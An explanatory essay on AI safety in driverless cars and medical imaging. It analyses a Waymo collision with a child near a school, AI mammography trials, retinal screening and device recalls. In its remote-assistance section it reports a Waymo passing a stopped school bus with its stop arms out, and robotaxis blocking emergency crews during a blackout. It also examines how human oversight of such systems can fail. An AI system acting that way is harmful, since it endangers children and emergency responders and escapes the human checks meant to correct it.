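In the local report *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, Newton argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier, since it was doing 17 mph just beyond a 15 mph zone. That does not follow, because a car leaving the zone at exactly 15 mph would need to accelerate only gently, at less than 1 metre per second squared, to reach 17 mph before it had to brake. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the zone. Newton also reports that the NTSB concluded the car had not behaved recklessly, but the agency's preliminary account contains no such finding.

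The question of caution remains even if the car obeyed every limit. A rough calculation shows how much a lower speed might have mattered. For a car braking at a constant rate a over a distance d,

v_f² = v_0² − 2ad

where v_0 is the speed at which braking begins and v_f is the speed at the end. Waymo's figures give 2ad = 17² − 6² = 253, in miles per hour squared. To stop completely in the same distance with the same braking, the car would have had to approach at √253, or about 16 mph.

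So a car going only about 1 mph slower would have stopped just short of her. Braking from 6 mph to a stop takes very little distance, because a slow car covers little ground. If the car had kept to the 15 mph limit that had ended 40 feet earlier, it would have stopped with a little room to spare.

This is an illustration rather than a finding about the crash, because it assumes that the girl comes into view at the same distance ahead of the car and takes the same path. A car that had driven more slowly along the street would have been somewhere else when she ran out. She might then have crossed well ahead of it, or it might have been just as close. She was crossing from the car's left and was hit near its right headlight, so she had nearly cleared the front of the car. A child running at 3 metres per second covers half a metre in less than 0.2 seconds, so a car arriving slightly later might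 also have missed her.

The same method can compare reacting fast with arriving slowly. Suppose that the Waymo responded in 0.2 seconds and that both it and the reference driver then braked at 7 metres per second squared. For the Waymo to hit the girl at 6 mph, she must have come into view about 5.1 metres ahead. To hit her at 14 mph, the reference driver must have responded in about 0.5 seconds. With those values fixed, the impact speed depends on the approach speed as follows.

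| Approach speed | Impact speed, 0.2-second response | Impact speed, 0.5-second response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | 10 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops | 4 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops | Stops |

The Waymo's quicker response helps a great deal at 17 mph. But a person with ordinary reactions approaching at 13 mph would have hit the girl more gently than the Waymo did, and at 12 mph would not have hit her at all. In this example, reacting 0.3 seconds faster helped about as much as approaching 3 or 4 mph more slowly.

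The top row shows a weakness in using the reference driver as the only test. If Waymo had programmed its cars to pass school queues at 25 mph, the car would have hit the girl much harder but still beaten the reference driver, who would also have been driving at 25 mph. Kusano and colleagues describe the test as one of many that Waymo uses to decide whether software is ready, so the company may well check approach speeds in other ways. It has not published such a check for this street.

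### Planning for people the car cannot see

No sensor on the car could have detected the girl through the Suburban, but the car could still have allowed for someone being there, since a line of stopped vehicles outside a school at half past eight is a likely place for children to step out.

The simplest rule is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which a hidden person could appear. If that distance is d, the response time is t and the braking rate is a, the speed v must satisfy

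vt + v²/(2a) ≤ d

A vehicle that responds in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 7 metres per second squared can stop in time for a child who appears 5 metres ahead if it is travelling at no more than about 16 mph. If the child appears 3 metres ahead, the limit is about 12 mph. Cutting the response time to zero would raise each limit by only about 3 mph.

Finding d is harder, because it depends on who might be hidden and how they might move. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner that works this out as the car drives. It tracks every position a hidden road user could occupy, given limits on how fast they can move. Several times a second, it generates many possible speed plans and checks each one in two ways. The plan must avoid a collision if, as expected, nobody emerges. At each stage of the plan, the car must also still be able to brake to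 a stop without hitting anyone who could emerge. The planner picks the smoothest and quickest plan that passes both checks. If none passes, it brakes using the safe fallback from the previous round.

They tested it in simulation on a road that rises over a crest, which cuts the car's view from 50 metres to 15. The target speed was 15 metres per second, or about 34 mph, and a stationary car might be waiting just out of sight. They compared three planners:

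- A planner that considered only visible objects held its speed and could not stop in time when the stationary car came into view.
- A planner with an added safety filter, which checked for possible hidden cars, drove on normally for two seconds and then braked as hard as it could, whether or not anything was there. It stopped just in time for the stationary car. When the road was empty, it sped up again until the filter stepped in once more.
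- The full planner slowed down smoothly before the crest. It stopped in time when the car was there and never needed an emergency stop.

By the stopping rule above, the simulated car, with its weaker brakes and 15 metres of visible road, should go no faster than about 25 mph. The first planner was going about 9 mph faster. The researchers assumed perfect perception of everything in view, so the three planners had the same information and differed only in judgment.

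One simulated crest is a narrow test, and a hidden car is easier to plan for than a hidden child. The guarantee covers hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, which a child running out in the middle of a block may not do. A planner that allowed for a child in every nearby gap between parked cars could hardly move. For streets like the one in Santa Monica, somebody has to decide how likely a child is to run out and how much risk to accept. As a next step, Nyberg and colleagues propose weighting possible futures by probability.

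Engineers can also train a planner to be more careful. *OnCue* (2026) describes tests in which a hidden hazard emerges at a chosen moment. The researchers trained an existing planner, LatentDriver, partly on demonstrations of how to avoid such hazards. In 484 new tests, its collision rate was 54.8 percentage points lower than that of a version trained only on recordings of ordinary driving. The share of tests with a safe response rose from 6.5% to 37.8%, which is still a minority.

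The retrained planner was more careful, but it made less progress along its route, and it had more contact with other road users than the comparison version did, although less than the original planner. Collisions still fell by about 35 points in the 114 to 116 tests where the retrained planner would have travelled at least as far as the comparison version on an empty road, so some of the improvement came from better choices rather than slower driving.

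### How slow is slow enough

Waymo's defenders can point out that slowing down for parked vehicles would delay traffic on a large share of city streets, even though children rarely run out. A three-mile trip takes about 7 minutes at a steady 25 mph and 15 minutes at 12 mph. Passengers who found that delay intolerable might go back to driving themselves, and a slow car can provoke the driver behind into overtaking dangerously. Requiring every car to creep past every parked van would probably do more harm than good.

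This is a strong argument against slowing down everywhere, but a weak one against slowing down beside a school at drop-off time. Driving 100 metres at 13 mph instead of 17 mph takes four seconds longer. The need to slow down is also easy to recognise in advance, because the school is on the map, the hours are predictable, and the car had just stopped outside. A company could also keep its cars away at those hours, as Austin's school district asked Waymo to do. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's district asked for this too. That would avoid the risk from the car, but parents who had planned to use a robotaxi for the school run would need another way to get there, most likely a car with a human driver.

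The other reply, that few human drivers would have done better, is probably true. The Waymo was already 8 mph below the limit, and in the table an attentive person driving at the limit hits the girl before the brakes have any effect. Only a driver going below about 14 mph does better than the Waymo did. Some parents and teachers who know the street may drive that slowly past the queue, but nobody has published the speeds of the other cars that morning.

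If the reply is right, it supports the claim that replacing a typical driver with a Waymo on that street reduced the danger to children. NHTSA, however, is asking whether the car was cautious enough for the place and time. A car can be better than most drivers and still go too fast past a school, since most drivers may do so too. Waymo can also slow its whole fleet near schools with one software update, but no one can change how parents drive that way.

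In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), a model it developed with Delft University of Technology. The older model simulates when a person would react to a threat. ReD also simulates how a careful driver handles uncertainty about what others will do, and it can slow down or move over before a conflict begins. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) set out the approach. Waymo employed several of the researchers behind that paper and paid for part of the university's work, so an outside check on the model's standard of careful driving would be useful.

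Engineers could start ReD at the left turn onto the street, rather than when the girl appeared, and see how fast it drives past the queue. If it also drove at 17 mph, Waymo would have a much stronger case that its car was careful enough. The comparison with a driver who hits her at 14 mph would seem irrelevant if ReD drove at 12 mph. When Waymo announced the model, it gave no result for Santa Monica.

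## Medical imaging: from finding more to helping patients

A missed tumour can take years to harm a patient, whereas any crash caused by a driverless car's dangerous choice usually follows within seconds. Finding a tumour helps the patient only if several people then respond correctly. Because the effect on patients takes so long to appear, researchers often measure only whether the software found the disease.

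### From a scan to an outcome

Breast screening and the care that follows involve several steps, each with its own measures. A radiographer takes a mammogram, which is an X-ray of the breast, and software marks suspicious areas. A radiologist looks at the marks and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. If a biopsy confirms cancer, doctors treat her, and she may live longer as a result.

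| Step | Common measures | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the image | Share of images clear enough to read | Whether anyone finds the disease in them |
| Marking the image | Sensitivity and specificity of the software alone | Whether the radiologist acts on the mark |
| Calling back and diagnosing | Cancers found per 1,000 women; share of women called back who have cancer | Whether finding the cancer helps |
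| Treating | Biopsies and operations; size of the tumour | Whether the patient needed the treatment |
| Outcome | Cancers that appear between screenings; deaths; quality of life | Which earlier step made the difference |

Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test correctly identifies as healthy. Measuring either specificity or sensitivity requires knowing who had cancer, which nobody knows on the day of the screening, so researchers wait and count the women who are diagnosed later. Two large American studies waited up to a year, while a Swedish trial waited about two years. A longer wait reveals more missed cancers, which lowers the measured sensitivity. The difference between a sensitivity of 85% in the United States and 74% in Sweden therefore doesn't show that American radiologists are better at detecting cancer.

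Few developers measure patient outcomes, the last row of the table. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) reviewed every AI device the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 1,059 were for radiology. The researchers could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials, and only three to trials whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. They found many of the trials through links in FDA documents, so they probably missed some. Even ten times as many outcome trials would cover only about 2% of the devices.

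### Computer-aided detection in the United States

Radiologists in the United States have already widely adopted one kind of software that detected breast cancers well in tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how it spread. The FDA approved CAD in 1998, after promising studies on test sets of mammograms, but by 2001 radiologists were using it for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

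The early studies measured whether the software marked cancers on selected mammograms, and it often did. In a clinic, though, nearly all mammograms are normal. On the most optimistic view that Lehman and colleagues consider, CAD helps a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, but it also puts 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. The radiologist has to act on the one useful mark and dismiss the others, and so still does most of the hard work of telling cancer from harmless tissue.

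In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published a study of CAD in routine use. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 centres, seven of which adopted CAD during the study. The results at those seven centres were as follows:

| | Before CAD | After CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 |
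| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Invasive cancers found per 1,000 | 2.98 | 2.63 |
| In-situ cancers found per 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.57 |

Of these changes, only the fall in specificity and the rise in biopsies were statistically significant. The team estimated that CAD led radiologists to call back about 157 women, and doctors to perform about 15 biopsies, for each additional cancer found. That cancer might be in situ, meaning the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts, and some in-situ cancers would never spread.

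The study included only 156 women with cancer after the centres adopted CAD, so it could easily have missed a real improvement in sensitivity. By contrast, AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that Gromet's group found in 2008 that CAD made a single radiologist more sensitive, with only a small increase in women called back.

Lehman and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference, so inexperience with CAD does not explain the result. As in Fenton's study, the detection rate rose only for in-situ cancers, from 0.9 per 1,000 without CAD to 1.2 with it.

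Lehman and colleagues also looked at 107 radiologists who used CAD only some of the time. These radiologists detected 83.3% of cancers with CAD and 89.6% without it. One possible reason is that they paid less attention to areas the software had left unmarked. The researchers advise caution because this was a subgroup and most of these radiologists used CAD for nearly all their mammograms.

Neither study was randomised, and centres that bought CAD may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not correct for. But a large benefit would have been hard to miss in 625,625 mammograms. By then CAD was costing more than $400 million a year. Fenton's 2015 commentary, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technologies until large studies have proved that they work in real use.

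### The Swedish trial

The best evidence on current AI comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *The Lancet*, January 2026) reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI sorted the mammograms into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and highlighted suspicious findings.

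The sorting saved a lot of work. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single radiologist. That means about 1.1 readings per mammogram instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction of 44.2% and the detection rates in the first row below.

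| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive cancers between screenings | 75 | 89 |
| Cancers between screenings larger than about 2 cm | 38 | 48 |

In Fenton's study, CAD added false alarms without clearly finding more cancer. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers at the same specificity. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women in MASAI, which also found no increase in false positives. Radiologists called back 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not, but the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

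Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test whether AI-supported reading was worse than standard reading, allowing for up to 20% more cancers diagnosed between screenings. These cancers were 12% less common with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial narrowly met this standard. It did not establish that AI reduces these cancers, because a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

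The 12% reduction is based on small numbers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply roughly 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, about 11 times as many as MASAI had, for an 80% chance of detecting it. A single trial therefore probably won't settle the question soon.

The trial also tested AI together with radiologists, who still read every mammogram, so it provides little evidence about AI reading alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* covers another prospective study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). In a Korean study, AI raised a single radiologist's cancer detection rate from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. The review combines the three studies into one figure but advises against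 using it because the studies addressed different questions.

### Cancers found and cancers prevented

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow so slowly that a woman would have died of something else without ever noticing them. Overdiagnosis means finding disease that would never have caused harm. A woman with an overdiagnosed cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy she did not need, yet her case counts as a success in the detection rate. No test at the time of diagnosis can reliably distinguish her from a woman whose life was saved by screening.

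The number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, is a better measure of benefit than the number of cancers AI detects. Most interval cancers are found because the woman has symptoms, so they are rarely harmless. If AI finds dangerous cancers early, fewer interval cancers should appear in the following two years, but the number will stay the same if it finds only harmless ones.

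MASAI's sensitivity figure partly reflects each of these possibilities. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the number of interval cancers. It was 80.5% with AI (6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000) and about 74% with standard reading (5.0 out of 6.76). If AI had found the same 6.4 but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78% (6.4 out of 8.16). About two thirds of the improvement would therefore have appeared even if every extra cancer had been harmless.

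Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the remaining extra cancers would presumably have grown slowly and turned up at the next screening or later, and finding those early may well have helped. The rest would be overdiagnosis.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this to suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Gommers and colleagues' results give this view some support, since sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, the reverse of the pattern with CAD. But a slow-growing invasive cancer that would never have caused harm would also be small and confined to the breast when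 screening found it. The panel's explanation is plausible, but the trial has not yet tested it.

Later screenings could show whether the extra cancers AI found would have appeared anyway or were overdiagnosed. If they would have appeared anyway, the AI group should have fewer new cancers in later rounds, and the two groups' total numbers of cancers should converge. If they were overdiagnosed, the AI group's total would stay higher permanently. This test works only if both groups' later scans are read the same way, because using AI in only one group would keep finding extra cancers there.

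Deaths would be the most convincing measure, but a difference in deaths is even harder to detect. The AI group had about 11 fewer interval cancers. Suppose that a quarter of those women would otherwise have died of the disease and that earlier detection saved half of them. AI would then have prevented one or two deaths among 53,000 women, too few for a trial of this size to distinguish from chance. Finding the other extra cancers might prevent more deaths, but only after many years. For now, the evidence that AI-supported reading saves lives is indirect and rests on earlier research about the benefits of treating breast cancer early.

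### A screening example

It is easier to see why holding specificity steady matters with whole numbers. Suppose that 100,000 women attend screening, of whom 600 have cancer and 99,400 do not. The first row below uses figures close to those of MASAI's standard group. The second raises sensitivity to 81% at the same specificity, and the third keeps that sensitivity but lowers specificity by two percentage points.

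| Sensitivity | Specificity | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 98.5% | 444 | 1,491 | 22.9% |
| 81% | 98.5% | 486 | 1,491 | 24.6% |
| 81% | 96.5% | 486 | 3,479 | 12.3% |

In the second row, radiologists find 42 more cancers without calling back any more healthy women. In the third, they find the same 42 but also call back 1,988 more women who don't have cancer, about 47 for each extra cancer. Specificity falls by only two points, but false alarms more than double because healthy women outnumber those with cancer by 166 to 1.

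*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out that these false alarms can cause anxiety and lead to unnecessary, invasive and costly procedures. Whether finding one more cancer justifies 47 false alarms depends on how much harm each false alarm does and how much it matters to find that cancer. If 10 of the 42 extra cancers were overdiagnosed, there would be about 62 false alarms for each cancer worth finding, and 10 women would also have had treatment they did not need.

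The radiologists in the third row are no better than those in the first at telling cancer from harmless tissue (d′ is 2.7 in the third row and 2.8 in the first). A radiologist could move from the first row to the third without perceiving any better, just by calling back more women. An advertisement could truthfully describe both the second and third rows as a rise in sensitivity from 74% to 81%.

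### Eye screening in Thai clinics

A system can also detect disease well but help fewer patients than its accuracy suggests because of where people use it. In these failures of use, the software works as designed, but the images, staff or follow-up care are not what its designers planned for. Failures of use differ from perception failures, in which the software misreads a usable image.

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can prevent blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes at local clinics and send the images to a specialist elsewhere, who can take up to ten weeks to reply. Google built a system that reads the photographs with more than 90% accuracy and can return a result in under ten minutes.

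In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics using the system. They worked with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. The researchers found a conflict between the image quality the software required and what clinics with limited resources could produce.

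Rejecting a poor photograph is a sensible precaution, like ChestLink passing a suspicious X-ray to a radiologist, but the safety of handing over a case depends on whether someone is available to take it. ChestLink's radiologist is in the same hospital system, whereas a Thai patient whose photograph is rejected may need to see a distant specialist.

Suppose the software rejects 20% of photographs and detects 91% of the serious disease in the rest. If half of the patients with rejected photographs never see a specialist, the clinic identifies 83% of the patients who have the disease. If the software instead read the poor photographs too, and caught 75% of the disease in them, the clinic would identify 88%, even though the software's measured accuracy would be lower. Rejecting poor photographs would be better in a city where every patient sees a specialist the same day.

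The nurses' own readings were an unreliable fallback. Beede and colleagues report that most nurses felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present, but their ability to assess the photographs varied. A system that read even mediocre photographs consistently might therefore have improved on earlier practice.

There is also good evidence that the software could perform well in Thailand. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on 7,651 patients screened between December 2018 and March 2020. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. Its specificity was 95.4%, compared with 95.5% for the specialists. The specialists checked every image as a safety measure, and patients whose photographs were too poor to grade were among those referred. These arrangements made the programme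 safer but used the specialists' time, which was the scarce resource. The accuracy figures do not measure how many of the referred patients received treatment or kept their sight.

### Learning the wrong clue

Accuracy figures can also mislead us about what a model perceives. A model trained on thousands of labelled scans will use anything in them that predicts the label, including features unrelated to the disease. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

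The best-known example involves collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat one by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out, and then take another X-ray to check the result. Hospital archives therefore contain many X-rays that show both a collapsed lung and a drain. A model trained on them can learn to look for the drain, which is much easier to see than the faint edge of the lung.

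An average can hide how much harm this could do. Suppose a test set contains 100 collapsed lungs, 80 of them with a drain. The model detects 76 of the 80 with a drain and 8 of the 20 without, so its overall sensitivity is 84%. But the patients with drains have already been diagnosed and treated. Patients who arrive at an emergency department with an undiagnosed collapsed lung have no drain, and the model would find only 40% of them. These numbers are invented, but the same problem can arise whenever the clue is common in the test set and absent where doctors need the model.

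This is a perception failure, although it looks like good perception in testing. In the formula for H, the model's m was always higher than it appeared in the test. A larger test set from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem, because its images would also show drains. Engineers can find it by testing the model separately on patients with and without drains, or by covering the tube in the image and checking whether the model's answer changes.

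Other clues are harder to spot than a tube. Hospitals often X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, so a model might associate that machine's images with serious disease. Its apparent skill at detecting disease would then depend partly on how worried the doctors already were. At a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone, the model could raise many false alarms, even if the patients were no different.

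### Device recalls and reported injuries

Failures that testing misses sometimes lead to recalls, in which a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device already on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices by November 2024. Those 60 devices had 182 recalls in total. Of these, 109 were for errors in diagnosis or measurement, and 79 came within a year of FDA clearance, about twice the usual rate for devices cleared by the same route.

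Nearly all AI devices reach the US market by that route, which does not require the manufacturer to test them prospectively on patients. After adjusting for factors such as company type and medical specialty, Lee and colleagues found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. This may be because validation catches faults early, or because companies that validate their products are more careful in general.

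*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that manufacturers had recalled 30 of 692 radiology devices (4.3%) and 13 of 211 other devices (6.2%). After adjustment, the researchers estimated a somewhat higher recall risk for radiology devices, but with so much uncertainty that neither comparison means much.

An AI device can be recalled for reasons other than a failure of its AI. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 2.1% of software-only devices, compared with 12.1% of those that combined software with hardware. Some of the recalls that Lee and colleagues counted were for physical or biochemical hazards, which have little to do with what a model can detect.

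Recall records do not clearly separate perception failures from failures of use, and two studies of them give quite different impressions. Ren and colleagues found that problems with how people used the device were the most commonly reported type, affecting 12 of the 43 recalled devices. Problems with software operation affected 11, and problems with output affected 10. In contrast, Chen, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls*, attributed only 2 of 162 recalls to use error and 68 to software design.

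The two studies counted different things. Ren and colleagues collected problem reports from users and safety notices from manufacturers, and checked which devices were later recalled. A reported use problem was not necessarily the reason for the recall. Chen and colleagues used the root cause recorded for each recall, which comes mainly from the manufacturer's investigation. The same event could therefore appear in both lists under different headings. If clinics repeatedly feed a program images it cannot handle, a user may report a use problem, while the manufacturer concludes that the software should have rejected the images and records a design fault. Another 37 of the 162 recalls were still under investigation. We cannot determine from either study what share of failures came from misreading a good image.

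Reports of injuries are more alarming but harder to interpret. The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons track their instruments during sinus operations. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, which carries a Reuters investigation, says that the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, and has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. iTiger's *AI Integration in Hospitals Brings Risks of Surgical Errors and Misidentified Organs* says that Reuters also found reports of prenatal ultrasound software misidentifying body parts.

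If the reports are accurate, the ultrasound cases are perception failures, because the software identified the wrong thing. Any case in which the navigation system showed an instrument in the wrong place would also be a perception failure. But Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* cautions that the FDA reports are incomplete and do not establish that AI caused the increase. Surgeons may have used TruDi in many more operations after 2021, and lawsuits and publicity can prompt people to report problems they would once have ignored. Investigators would need to know how many operations took place before and after the AI was added, and what the screen showed the surgeon when each injury happened, to determine whether the AI made surgery more dangerous.

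## When a person is supposed to supply the judgment

Radiologists read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, and ChestLink leaves every suspicious X-ray to one. Companies that run driverless cars also employ people to answer requests from the cars. These arrangements suggest a way to repair the argument from perception:

1. The machine perceives better than a person.
2. A person judges better than the machine.
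3. Therefore the two together are safer than either one alone.

This version of the argument is at least clear about where the judgment is supposed to come from. But its conclusion holds only if the person's judgment affects what happens. The person needs the relevant evidence, enough time to consider it and the skill to interpret it. They also need some reason to disagree when the machine is wrong, because someone who accepts everything won't correct any of its mistakes.

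*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat the better performer when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The tasks varied widely, so the average predicts little about the results in a particular hospital or fleet.

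### One question about a school bus

Waymo's remote assistants advise its cars but do not drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They do not watch the cars continuously, and respond only when a car's software sends a request. If the software is wrong but registers no uncertainty, it may not send a request, and then no person has a chance to correct it.

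Time also limits what remote assistants can do. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says the average wait for advice is "a matter of seconds". A car travelling at 44 mph covers almost 100 metres in five seconds. Remote assistance therefore cannot help when a child runs out from behind a parked vehicle, and Waymo does not intend it for that.

A stationary car beside a school bus is a much better case for it. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. The NTSB reconstructed what followed, partly from video.

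An unoccupied Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver went by on the Waymo's side of the road before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

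The car was right to stop at first, and four human drivers had done worse by the time the assistant replied. Asking the assistant was also reasonable if the software was unsure, but the answer was wrong and the car acted on it. The NTSB has not said what the car would have done without a reply. If it would have stayed stopped, the human check caused the violation.

Waymo's letter says that its cars can reject bad advice, and gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. That car had its own evidence against the suggestion. In Austin, the question was about a fact the software was apparently unsure of, so the car had much less to check the answer against. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin event casts doubt on companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous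 advice. The doubt seems justified for answers to questions of fact, but less so for a suggested path into a visible obstacle.

It is harder to say why the assistant got it wrong, because the NTSB has not published what the assistant saw. Several explanations are possible, but none is established. A flashing light is off part of the time, so a single still image could show dark lamps, though it should still have shown the stop arms. The drivers going past might have made the bus seem inactive. Waymo judges its assistants on both correctness and handling time, which could encourage quick answers.

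Markey's office raises two other possibilities. The assistant may have had no US driving licence, like the roughly half of Waymo's assistants who work in the Philippines, though this is less likely because this assistant was in Michigan. Or a slow connection may have delivered outdated information. Waymo's median one-way delay from its American centres is about 0.15 seconds, so the connection would have to have been far slower than usual.

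The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) is overstated, because the NTSB has not determined the probable cause. The NTSB is also investigating a pass two days later, which involved a bus on a special-needs route, and another on 25 March. Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between January 2027 and January 2028.

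### How a second opinion can add errors

Whether such a check helps depends on which cases the cars refer to the assistants. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses and, without help, would illegally pass 20 of them. The cars refer the 100 cases in which their software is least certain, and these include all 20. If the assistants answer 2% of questions wrongly and the cars always obey, only 2 illegal passes remain. But if the cars refer all 1,000 cases, there will be 20 illegal passes, as many as with no help.

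Waymo's letter says that its cars request help in ambiguous situations "even if the ADS [automated driving system] can confidently proceed", and calls this "a helpful safety redundancy". A second opinion provides redundancy in the engineering sense only if one wrong opinion cannot cause harm by itself. So when a car has already stopped for a bus, a "Yes" should keep it there, but a "No" alone should not release it. Before the car moves, Waymo could also require the software to detect that the stop arms have folded, or a second assistant to agree.

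Such a rule would cause some delays. But sending a car past children after a wrong "No" is worse than holding up traffic after a wrong "Yes", so the threshold for releasing the car should be much stricter than for holding it. The simplest version would make every car wait for the stop arms to fold. A car that misread a parked, empty bus could then wait a long time, which is presumably one reason for having people the car can ask.

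### Too many questions at once

The same kind of check failed in a different way three weeks before the Austin event. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked a person for confirmation first, and the requests arrived faster than people could answer them.

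According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo testified that its cars coped early in the blackout but that remote assistance became overloaded as the outage continued into the evening. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, cites Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) instead reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The count of stoppages is more plausible, because one car can stop several times and 1,500 separate cars would have been about half of Waymo's fleet across all its cities.

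The delays affected other people. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. The hotline for emergency crews was another human fallback, and it failed as well. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and in at least one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes.

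This can happen even if every assistant answers correctly. Suppose 20 assistants can answer questions about dark signals and each answer takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 30 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 50 requests a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant.

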